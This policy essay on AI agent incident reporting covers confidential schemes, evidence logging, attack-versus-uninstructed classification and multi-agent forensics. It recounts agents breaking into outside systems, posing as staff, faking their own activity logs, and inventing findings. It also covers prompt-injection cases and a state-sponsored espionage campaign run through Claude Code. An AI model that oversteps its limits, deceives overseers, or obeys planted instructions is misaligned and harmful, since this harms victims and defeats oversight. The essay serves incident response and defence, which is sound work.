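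The FAA's rule on the use of reports suggests a better arrangement. Courts and regulators could not use the firm's confidential report against it, but they could still use its mail logs and any other evidence they obtained independently. The client could still sue, but reporting would leave the firm no worse off. A legislature would have to create this protection, because neither SAFE nor a single regulator could bind every court.

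The arrangement fails if the firm has deleted its logs. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies sometimes keep less documentation because they fear it will appear in court. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the company preserves the relevant records. This is a reason to adopt GovAI's fifth and sixth recommendations together. The safe harbour should also exclude deliberate concealment. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect such misreporting.

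### What takes the place of radar?

Flores also objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft enter forbidden airspace even if its pilot says nothing, whereas a developer may hold the only record of what its agent did. Accascina accepted the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

Radar also helps explain why pilots report, because a pilot who thinks a controller may have noticed a mistake has good reason to want the FAA's waiver. A developer who is confident that nobody else knows about an incident gains little from a safe harbour, because it can already protect itself by staying silent. An AI scheme therefore needs reports from people the developer doesn't control.

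Victims are the obvious source of reports, since Hugging Face detected OpenAI's attack without being told. They can report what reached their systems, though often not who sent it or why. Cloud providers are another possible source, since they may notice unusual traffic. Flores cites a case in which a cloud firewall caught an escape by ROME, an agent developed at Alibaba. The developers first took it for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records. A cloud provider might also hesitate to report a valuable customer, so a duty to report clear break-ins would help.

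Outside evaluators can find more because they may see an agent's transcripts. When four companies gave METR access, it found 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions. But a company can withdraw access that depends on its invitation. A contract or law would have to let evaluators report serious incidents without the company's approval.

Members of the public also need a way to report. Anyone can use the FLARE-AI form, but in July 2026 it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

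Collecting reports from several sources can reveal new events and fill in details about known ones. In the FAA's records of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. If an AI developer reports an incident, the company whose server the agent entered might report it too, and the timestamps in that second report could show that the developer left something out.

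None of these outsiders would notice an agent that misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network. Employees might, but they need protection from their employer as well as from a regulator. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes work in partnership with unions, but the AI industry has almost none, so its staff would probably have to rely on the law for protection.

A confidential scheme should go further than whistleblower laws such as California's by protecting an engineer who reports a near miss that broke no law, or who admits to giving an agent the wrong permissions. The engineer should be able to report directly to an outside body and speak to an analyst without the employer learning who called. Like CIRAS, the scheme would work less well for very small teams.

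These sources would give an AI scheme some of the independent evidence of incidents that radar gives aviation, though with large gaps. They would also make it riskier for a company not to report an incident, which may matter more than the number of reports the sources send.

### Confidential reports and public lessons

Accascina's rule for publication is "reports confidential, lessons public". ASRS already works this way. If SAFE shared its lessons only with members, a small company using a freely available model could repeat a mistake that 120 other organisations already understood.

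Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A description of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker, and a report might contain a customer's data. But a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment could easily claim a security concern. The SAFE draft gives companies ample opportunity to do this, because it lets them delay or limit the 30-day report for security, legal or investigative reasons.

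Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out specific dangers without giving it the final say. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. In practice, the scheme's staff could publish a warning about a type of failure while withholding the company's name and the technical details until the company had fixed the problem.

Hiding the company's name serves little purpose once an incident is public. The company's original report should still stay confidential, because it may contain an employee's frank account of what went wrong. The company can publish a separate factual statement, as SAFE's draft envisages.

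Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses will be the most valuable reports. An agent that tests a boundary but fails to cross it rarely makes the news, but another organisation may be running a similar agent behind a weaker boundary. That organisation needs to know what the agent tried to do and what stopped it, but it rarely needs to know which company owned the agent.

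### Checking the repairs

SAFE's 90-day update would be better than nothing, but it would come from the company that had the problem, which has an interest in declaring it solved. GovAI recommends requiring developers to produce a repair plan and then checking that they carry it out.

ASRS avoids this kind of follow-up because reporters might think it was taking sides. An AI scheme could keep the same distance by leaving a regulator or independent evaluator to check repairs after incidents that the law requires companies to report. For voluntary reports, the scheme would send the company a de-identified warning, ask for a reply and publish whether it received one. It could also watch for later reports of the same failure.

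Repairs to agents are difficult to check. Krell points out that agents' failures can vary from one run to the next, and that there may be no patch to install. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 8% of runs, about the rate in AISI's tests. If a repair does nothing and the runs are independent, the agent still has a 43% chance of behaving properly in ten runs in a row (0.92¹⁰). The evaluator would need 36 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and should vary the task in case the repair works only for the original wording.

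The evaluator must also test the same combination of agents that failed. The accountants' two payment agents, for example, could each pass any number of tests alone.

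## How can a report tell an attack from an agent acting on its own?

A repair works only if it fits the cause, and incidents that look alike from outside can have different causes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. From outside, this could have looked like an attack.

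If a criminal gang had done this, the first step would have been to warn the operators of other government websites about the gang. When an agent leaves its task on its own, investigators need to find out how its developer trained it, what instructions it had and why its limits failed. If a report confuses the two cases, staff may hunt for a gang that doesn't exist, or a company may retrain an agent that was following an attacker's planted text while the attacker moves on to another firm.

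Incidents without an attacker also differ from one another. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that treating the summer's test incidents as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong fixes. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts that Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

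### Instructed and uninstructed actions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026, gives definitions that separate attacks from an agent's own departures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it with two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

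An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event that nearly became an incident is a control near miss if the risk was reasonably foreseeable or imminent.

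"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. A footnote to the definition counts actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or come from a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored (altered to misbehave in chosen circumstances). The agencies would not treat prompt injection or a backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. The accountants' assistant therefore acted under instruction when it emailed a tax return because of text in a stranger's message, even though the instruction did not come from its owner.

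The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information, so one event can be both. The table applies these definitions to three cases, based on a plain reading of the text rather than any agency ruling.

| Event | Who directed the action | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications on the real government website | Nobody | Yes | Probably not, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised |
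| OpenAI's agent opens non-public files on the Australian portal | Nobody, on the published account | Yes | Yes |
| The accountants' assistant sends a tax return to a stranger who planted text | The stranger | No | Yes |

In the visa case, Hoefer explains, the practice form had failed to load and the model found the real one. A more reliable practice form might have prevented the incident. So the agent may not be solely at fault in an "uninstructed" incident. The agencies' examples include agents exploiting a weakness that human error introduced.

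### Evidence first, then reports

The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The first two, on preparation, say operators should restrict what agents can reach and how they communicate with one another, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. The next two concern detection. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) highlights a warning against relying only on AI to monitor AI. METR's president had told Congress that such reliance was close to normal practice among leading developers.

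The fifth practice covers evidence. According to the summary in National Law Review, investigators should have these materials to work with:

- time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including its reasoning text
- the model itself, in the version that acted, and the environment it acted in
- records of actions that the agent attempted and a safeguard rejected

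People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Investigators should also look at similar agents, which may have taken part or have the same fault.

If the model and its environment have been preserved, investigators can run the agent repeatedly in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without the suspicious message. If the agent misbehaves in nine of ten runs with the message and in none of ten without it, the message is probably the cause. One rerun would prove little, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs.

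The sixth and seventh practices cover shutting agents down and restarting them. Before a restart, the operator should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The last three practices concern reporting. Operators should first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on its way to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. They should then meet any legal duty to report and, after that, voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would not explain its behaviour. Finally, operators should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard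 USA.

An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, objects that the document is addressed to the companies whose agents cause incidents and neglects the organisations those agents affect. Those organisations hold evidence that the agent didn't write, including logs, which companies typically keep for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent got into the portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Some victims may therefore hear about an incident only after they have deleted the records that could explain it.

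### One planted message, two agents

An attack can easily look like misbehaviour, as in the example of the accountants' two agents, one of which reads suppliers' mail while the other pays invoices. Suppose the firm requires a partner's approval for any payment above $5,000, and an attacker posing as a supplier sends a message containing planted text. The mail agent then tells the payment agent to send $8,400 to a new account and says a partner has approved it. No partner has, but the payment agent sends the money.

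The explanation changes as investigators obtain more records.

| Record | What it contains | Likely conclusion from the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent's log | A colleague's claim of approval, no actual approval, and a payment | The payment agent ignored its limit |
| The messages the mail agent sent | A claim that no partner can confirm | The mail agent invented an approval |
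| The mail agent's full transcript | The planted text, followed by the claim | An outsider directed the payment |
| A telephone call to the real supplier | The supplier did not send the message | Somebody impersonated the supplier |

If there had been no attacker, and the mail agent had instead misread a genuine reminder and sent the payment agent exactly the same words, the payment agent's log would be identical. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart from that log alone, and if an outside payroll company ran the payment agent, it might have no other record.

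Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that attackers could use planted content to take over a multi-agent system even when its individual agents resisted such attacks on their own. So an investigator has to trace each instruction back to where it entered the system. Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording where each important input came from, when the system retrieved it and which agent used it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends also recording which agent received authority from whom.

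Under the agencies' definition, the payment counts as an instructed action because the attacker instructed it. But the payment agent also accepted another agent's claim that a partner had approved the payment, and that weakness would remain even without this attacker. The firm should warn other firms about the impersonator and make the payment agent check approvals at their source. A form that made the firm choose between "attack" and "control incident" would leave out one of these lessons.

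Official guidance could make the same distinction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The accountants would need both parts.

### When the answer is "not yet known"

BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, sponsored an article criticising the agencies' distinction. As summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, it argues that the exclusion of prompt injection is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens. An investigator does have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so the first question should be whose credentials the agent used.

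The definition avoids part of this problem because "uninstructed" depends on who directed an action, not on what the agent intended. Mondaq reports that AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* could still classify the event as one that needed no outside hacker.

The source of an instruction can be just as hard to find, though. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a backdoored model's transcript might contain no visible instruction. Ordinary security monitoring may also miss prompt injection, according to an account of a NIST workshop in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In practice, "uninstructed" often means that investigators looked for an instruction and found none, so how reliable the label is depends on where they looked.

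A report form could therefore ask, "Did anyone direct the agent to take this action?" and offer four answers:

- Yes, the operator or an authorised user did.
- Yes, an outsider or another adversary did.
- We found no such instruction in the records listed below.
- We do not know yet.

The form would have a separate question about which limit or safeguard failed, whatever the answer to the first. It should also keep observations apart from guesses about the agent's aims, as Eurasia Review recommends. The agent's explanation belongs with the guesses until other records support it.

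The first answer will sometimes be wrong, so reporters need a way to change it. The accountants' report might develop like this:

| Day | Answer | New evidence | Who should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not yet known | The payment agent's log | The bank and the reporting scheme |
| 5 | An outsider, suspected | Planted text in the mail agent's transcript | The agents' makers and other firms that use them |
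| 12 | An outsider, confirmed | The real supplier denies sending the message | Law enforcement and everyone who received an earlier version |

The scheme should keep every version with its date and should not penalise a firm for an honest first answer that turns out to be wrong. Neither the firm nor the scheme should wait for certainty before acting. On day 2 the firm can already stop both agents, ask the bank to recall the money and save the records. A warning marked "suspected" on day 5 is more useful to other firms than a confirmed one a week later.

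Some cases will never be resolved, and they should stay in the statistics as unknown. If a scheme receives 40 reports, of which 10 are attacks, 18 are uninstructed actions and 12 are unknown, then attacks make up between 25% (10 of 40) and 55% (22 of 40) of the total. Leaving out the unknown cases would give 36%, which looks more precise than the evidence allows. That figure could also mislead, because a company may prefer to describe itself as the victim of an attack rather than as the owner of an agent that broke its limits.

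### What Anthropic could see of GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an attack in which the people running the agents were the attackers. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

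The attackers lied to Claude about whom it was working for and divided the campaign into tasks that could each pass for legitimate security work. An analyst reading one agent's transcript might have mistaken the attack for an ordinary job, whereas a single log in the accountants' case makes an attack look like misbehaviour.

Anthropic recognised the campaign because it could examine activity across accounts. It could see what the attackers asked for, what Claude produced and which organisations the attackers were interested in. It banned the accounts, notified the organisations it had identified and contacted the authorities.

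But a developer sees a victim's network only through what its agents send and receive, and those agents may falsely report success. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator would also need the victims' logs to establish what the attackers took.

Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. This was a serious omission, because one of the main purposes of an attack report is to help find other victims. Anthropic may have given more detail to victims and governments in private, but that would not have helped targets it did not know about.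 Critics also wanted to see the evidence for blaming China.

Anthropic also first wrote in its announcement that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It marked the correction publicly, as a reporting scheme should.

### Warning other targets

Companies can already share this kind of information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies that mostly serve a single industry. American banks and other financial companies have had one since 1999. A member that discovers an attack sends the centre the technical traces, and the centre passes them to other members, without the victim's name if the victim prefers. Members can then look for the same attacker in their own systems. Government agencies can spread warnings further. An industry representative quoted in Federal News Network's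 *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said that shared information lets CISA and the FBI warn potential victims before an attack reaches them.

Senders can limit how widely a warning is shared by using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
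| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The accountants could label the impersonator's email address green so that other firms could block it. They could label the planted text red while the agents' maker worked on a fix. The agencies' ten practices carry the label TLP:CLEAR. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they depend on trust or a contract between the people who use them.

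Security researchers delay publishing details that would help an attacker. A researcher who finds a weakness tells the maker privately, and the two work towards a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for weaknesses in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline stops a maker from keeping the weakness secret indefinitely. If attackers are already using the weakness, users need a warning much sooner, even if it contains only advice on protecting themselves. The same approach would have suited GTG-1002, because Anthropic could have published network addresses without explaining how to repeat the attack.

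In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies that share this information do not face antitrust liability for doing so or lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection. The public cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

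This protection lapsed in October 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress has since extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. In early December negotiators were still discussing a temporary funding law to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That law could include another short extension, as September's did.

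Even if the law is extended permanently, it might not cover every agent incident, because Congress wrote it with cyberattacks in mind. A description of how an agent got into another company's systems may well count as a cyber threat indicator, but the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police fits the term much less easily. A company could therefore have clearer legal protection for reporting an attack than for reporting that its own agent went beyond its task.

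## What should a report contain when several agents took part?

A report that contains only "Our agent ordered the goods twice" may be enough to start an inquiry, but it doesn't explain the second order. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues proposed deciding what a report on an AI agent should contain by listing the possible causes of a failure, then asking what evidence would help to confirm or rule out each one.

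### Causes and evidence for one agent

The approach comes from accident investigation. Aviation investigators classify causes at four levels, from an unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation's management. For agents, Ezell and colleagues use three groups of causes.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding | An OpenAI update in April 2025 made a model excessively flattering; OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone |
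| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A customer service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up orders |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out | A programming agent overlooks part of a program and plans to write it again |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for flaws that people can observe in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as humans do.

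One failure can have causes in all three groups. If planted text makes an agent leak a file, the scaffolding may have lacked a good filter, the agent may have had access to a malicious web page, and the agent may have mistaken the text for its user's request. Each cause may need a different repair, so investigators who stop at the first cause may leave the other two in place.

The evidence also comes in three kinds: logs, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. The reasoning text in the logs can help identify causes in any group, while details about a tool mostly help with those related to context. A report should include redacted logs, the exact model and version, and a description of each tool. The company should keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and a record of each tool's state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents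 of the cart on a shopping site.

Users hold some of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had access to a user's computer and changed the system, leaving the machine unusable. The agent's developer may have no record of what the user had permitted or what software was installed.

The framework describes one agent and its surroundings. It can treat a message from a second agent as input to the first, much like a web page. But the second agent's log contains the same message as an output, and somebody has to confirm that the two entries match.

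### What a second agent adds

A report on several agents needs more fields than a report on one. The table compares these extra fields with two recent lists. The first is the evidence that members of SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, would have to preserve, according to Axios and the web-agent company TinyFish. The second is from IR 8621, NIST's report on a May 2026 workshop about AI incidents, as ExecutiveGov summarises it.

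| Field | Question it answers | SAFE's list | NIST's workshop report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of each running copy | Which copy of the agent acted? | Agent identities | Stronger management of agents' identities |
| Operator and model version | Who ran it, and on which model? | Not named | Detailed records of deployed models, agents and outside suppliers |
| Delegated authority | Who allowed it to act, and within what limits? | Permissions and credentials | Permissions and credentials |
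| Messages between agents | What did the agents tell each other? | Not named, though agent traces may include them | Traceability across agents' workflows |
| Writes to shared storage | What did one agent leave for others to read? | Not named, though tool calls may include them | Not named |
| Refused actions | What did an agent or a safeguard decline to do? | Not named | Not named |
| Human approvals | What exactly did a person agree to? | Human approval events | Not named |

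SAFE's list has nine categories, according to TinyFish. The two descriptions do not name all of them, so an item marked "not named" may still be in the draft. SAFE would also review more than the agents, including safeguards, monitoring, human operations and suppliers, according to the Linux Foundation.

TinyFish argues that a list of evidence to preserve also determines which incidents institutions can see at all. The argument has some merit when several agents are involved. If a list omitted messages between agents, each firm could preserve everything on it and still have no evidence connecting its own agent to the others. The claim is too strong for SAFE, whose members would have to report a break-in whatever evidence survived.

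The identity field has to distinguish between copies of the same agent. "The supplier's agent" is too vague if the supplier runs fifty copies at once, each dealing with a different customer. NIST (2026) describes a project that would help computer systems distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and link each action to an identity. The identifier should come from the scaffolding or the network, because an agent can write any name in a message.

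A report that listed only direct messages would miss contact through shared storage, such as when one agent leaves a note in a file and another reads it an hour later. This contact is easy to overlook because the notes aren't addressed to anyone. Redwood Research found that in the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to be isolated encountered an unsanctioned message board and joined in.

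Refused actions can show how close an incident came to being stopped. Suppose one copy of an agent declines a suspicious payment and a second copy, given the same request, makes it. The refusal suggests that the agent can sometimes recognise the problem, and shows when a person could have been alerted.

Recorded messages also help investigators rerun an incident. An agent's behaviour can vary between runs, so an incident with several agents is especially hard to reproduce. If each of three agents independently repeats its original behaviour in 80% of reruns, all three will do so only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With the original messages, an investigator can rerun one agent and feed it exactly what the other two sent.

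The firm that uses an agent may not hold these records. The workshop's participants pointed out that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control them, and recommended contracts that promise notification, audit rights and evidence. A firm has to negotiate those terms before an incident.

Common standards are some way off. In comments to NIST about agents, several organisations, including CSET, called logging standards underdeveloped, according to a Technology Policy Institute summary (2026). NIST plans to look at its own guidance on logs, but MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines. ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on what AI incident reports should contain, is still in preparation. NIST slides list the frameworks analysed for it so far, including reporting forms for medical devices, a catalogue of software weaknesses and the EU's AI Act. Most of these deal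 with one product or one flaw at a time.

### Twenty laptops

Suppose the accountants need ten laptops. A partner approves one purchase of up to $9,000, and the firm's buying agent places the order with a supplier's sales agent. The buying agent also adds each order to a shared list. A payment company's agent reads that list and pays any invoice under $10,000 that matches an order.

Twenty laptops arrive, and $18,000 leaves the accountants' bank account. Each of the three companies produces a short log of what its agent sent or did, with times from its own clock.

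| Log | Time | Entry | What the agent sent or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 10:00:00 | B1 | Orders ten laptops for $9,000; adds order 501 to the shared list |
| Accountants | 10:00:02 | B2 | Orders ten laptops for $9,000; adds order 502 to the shared list |
| Supplier | 10:00:04 | S1 | Tells the buying agent that it cannot confirm the order and asks for it again |
| Supplier | 10:00:06 | S2 | Accepts orders 501 and 502 and ships twenty laptops |
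| Supplier | 10:00:07 | S3 | Sends the payment company an invoice for each order |
| Payment company | 10:00:05 | P1 | Matches both invoices to the shared list and pays $18,000 |

The accountants' log proves that their agent ordered twice, but it doesn't show why or whether the supplier shipped anything. Anyone with only this log would probably suspect that the buying agent was faulty.

The supplier's log proves that its agent asked for a repeat and then treated two order numbers as two orders. It does not prove that the customer wanted only ten laptops, because the customer could have sent a second, genuine order at the same moment.

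The payment company's log contains nothing suspicious, since both invoices matched an order and were under the limit. The company would have no reason to report the payment.

Joining the logs by sorting all six entries by time gives a misleading sequence. The buying agent appears to send its second order at 10:00:02, before the supplier asks for a repeat at 10:00:04, so it seems that the supplier's request cannot have caused the duplicate.

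The supplier's clock is three seconds fast. The six events actually happened one second apart, and the request came at 10:00:01, before the second order. Each message between the companies here takes less time than the difference between their clocks, so sorting events by timestamp can put an effect before its cause.

Message identifiers solve this if each message carries its own unique identifier and the identifier of whatever it answers. S1 answers B1, B2 answers S1, S2 accepts B1 and B2, S3 bills for what S2 accepted, and P1 pays the invoices in S3.

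| Position | Sorted by clock | Sorted by message identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1: first order | B1: first order |
| 2 | B2: second order | S1: supplier asks for the order again |
| 3 | S1: supplier asks for the order again | B2: second order |
| 4 | P1: payment | S2: supplier accepts both orders and ships |
| 5 | S2: supplier accepts both orders and ships | S3: invoices |
| 6 | S3: invoices | P1: payment |

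The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out the reasoning in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). It needs three rules:

- Events in a single process happen in the order in which the process carries them out.
- The sending of a message comes before its receipt.
- If one event comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third.

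If no chain of these steps connects two events, the rules don't determine which came first. The first rule applies to each running copy separately, which is another reason to give each copy its own identity.

The identifiers can also show roughly how far apart the clocks were. S1 answers B1 and B2 answers S1, so the supplier's agent must have sent S1 between 10:00:00 and 10:00:02 on the accountants' clock. The supplier's clock read 10:00:04 when S1 was sent, so it was two to four seconds ahead.

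This matters if a partner tried to cancel the order by another route, such as the supplier's website. The supplier accepted both orders at 10:00:06 on its own clock, which was between 10:00:02 and 10:00:04 on the accountants' clock. A cancellation at 10:00:05 on the accountants' clock would have come too late, but the investigator would need more evidence to tell whether one at 10:00:03 did.

The extra fields show that both orders cite the partner's approval, which covered only one purchase, and that the payment agent checked only the shared list and the amount. The supplier's tool records might show why its agent could not confirm the first order. For instance, the stock system may have been slow to respond.

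The joined record still does not prove that S1 caused the second order, because the buying agent might have placed it anyway. To test this, an investigator could rerun the agent with and without S1. Even a clear result would not show how much each of the three agents contributed.

Nothing in the example requires the three companies to pool their logs, either. According to ExecutiveGov, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would be unlikely to investigate a case as small as ten unwanted laptops.

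### Logs that reveal later changes

The supplier might want S1 removed, since that line makes the supplier's agent look responsible. An employee could delete it from an ordinary log without leaving a trace, but a tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable.

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. Each fingerprint in the log also covers the one before it. If H is the hash function, the fingerprints for the supplier's first two entries are:

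h₁ = H(S1)

h₂ = H(h₁, S2)

If the supplier deletes S1, h₂ no longer matches the log. But the supplier owns the log and could calculate new fingerprints for the shortened version, so somebody else has to hold a copy of h₂. If the sales agent had sent h₂ to the payment company with the invoices, the shortened log would not match the payment company's copy.

This protection begins only when a fingerprint leaves the company, and the supplier can rewrite anything before then. The supplier could also keep two versions of the log and give different fingerprints to different customers, who would find out only by comparing fingerprints.

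A tamper-evident log also can't prove that an entry was true when it was written. If the sales agent falsely recorded that the stock system was down, the log would preserve the false entry. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack, so agents shouldn't have access to the software that writes the log.

Fingerprints also won't reveal an event that was never logged, but the other companies' records can help. If the supplier had never logged S1, the accountants' log would still contain a reply to it, and an investigator would know to ask for the missing message.

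Investigators can damage evidence too. NHIMG, which sells courses on managing the identities of software and machines, recommends checking that information added to a log later does not overwrite the original. An investigator who finds that the supplier's clock was three seconds fast should therefore put the corrected times in a new column and keep the originals.

### Sorting failures into types

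A scheme that collects thousands of reports needs categories to find patterns in them. Ezell and colleagues group causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and these categories could be applied to each agent in the laptop case. For the buying agent, the supplier's request is a contextual factor, and sending the order again under a new number is a cognitive error. For the payment agent, an instruction to check only the list and the amount is a system factor or a contextual one, depending on who wrote it.

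Other classifications sort failures of the whole group. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 types of failure in three categories:

- faults in how people specified or designed the system
- breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or failing to ask for clarification
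- missing, incomplete or incorrect checks of the result

The taxonomy came from transcripts, and experts who applied it independently agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement). A reporting scheme needs that consistency, because analysts will miss patterns if they code the same event differently.

In the laptop case, an analyst could record that the sales agent failed to ask whether order 502 was a repeat, and that the payment agent's check was incomplete. But MAST is based largely on systems in which one developer has several agents work on a shared task, such as writing software. The supplier and the accountants are parties to the same transaction, but their interests overlap only partly.

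*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. Conflict happens when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high.

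The duplicate order looks like miscoordination, because all three companies wanted one delivery and one payment. But it would be a conflict if the supplier had trained its agent to maximise sales and the agent had learned that asking for an order again often produces a second sale. If the payment agent also earned a fee on every payment, and the two agents had settled into letting doubtful invoices through, it would be collusion.

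All six log entries could be identical in the three versions. The versions differ in what each company trained or instructed its agent to do. That information is in the system documentation, which a competitor is unlikely to hand over with a first report. Analysts can often use MAST's categories as soon as they have the transcripts, but they should leave the Foundation's categories blank until they have evidence about the agents' goals, because calling an incident "collusion" accuses two companies of something much worse than a muddled order.

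### What Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI could each see

After an incident in October 2026, both the organisation that ran the agents and their target published accounts. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was studying how agents behave when their task is impossible. It asked its agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It also told them repeatedly never to stop or give up.

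On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs. Some posed as staff. The security news site BleepingComputer covered the case on 16 November using both organisations' accounts, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on a Russian technology blog.

Epoch noticed the suspicious activity and set up a test version of the API that the agents were trying to use. It also opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The table compares the published facts with what each organisation could establish from its own records alone.

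| Question | Trajectory Labs, the tester | Epoch AI, the target |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | It wrote the task, including the instruction to keep going | Traffic alone would not reveal the task |
| Did anyone tell the agents to break in or pose as staff? | It reports giving no direct instruction to do either | Traffic alone could not distinguish this from a deliberate attack |
| Which model were they using? | Gemini 4 Argon | Epoch could not confirm this independently |
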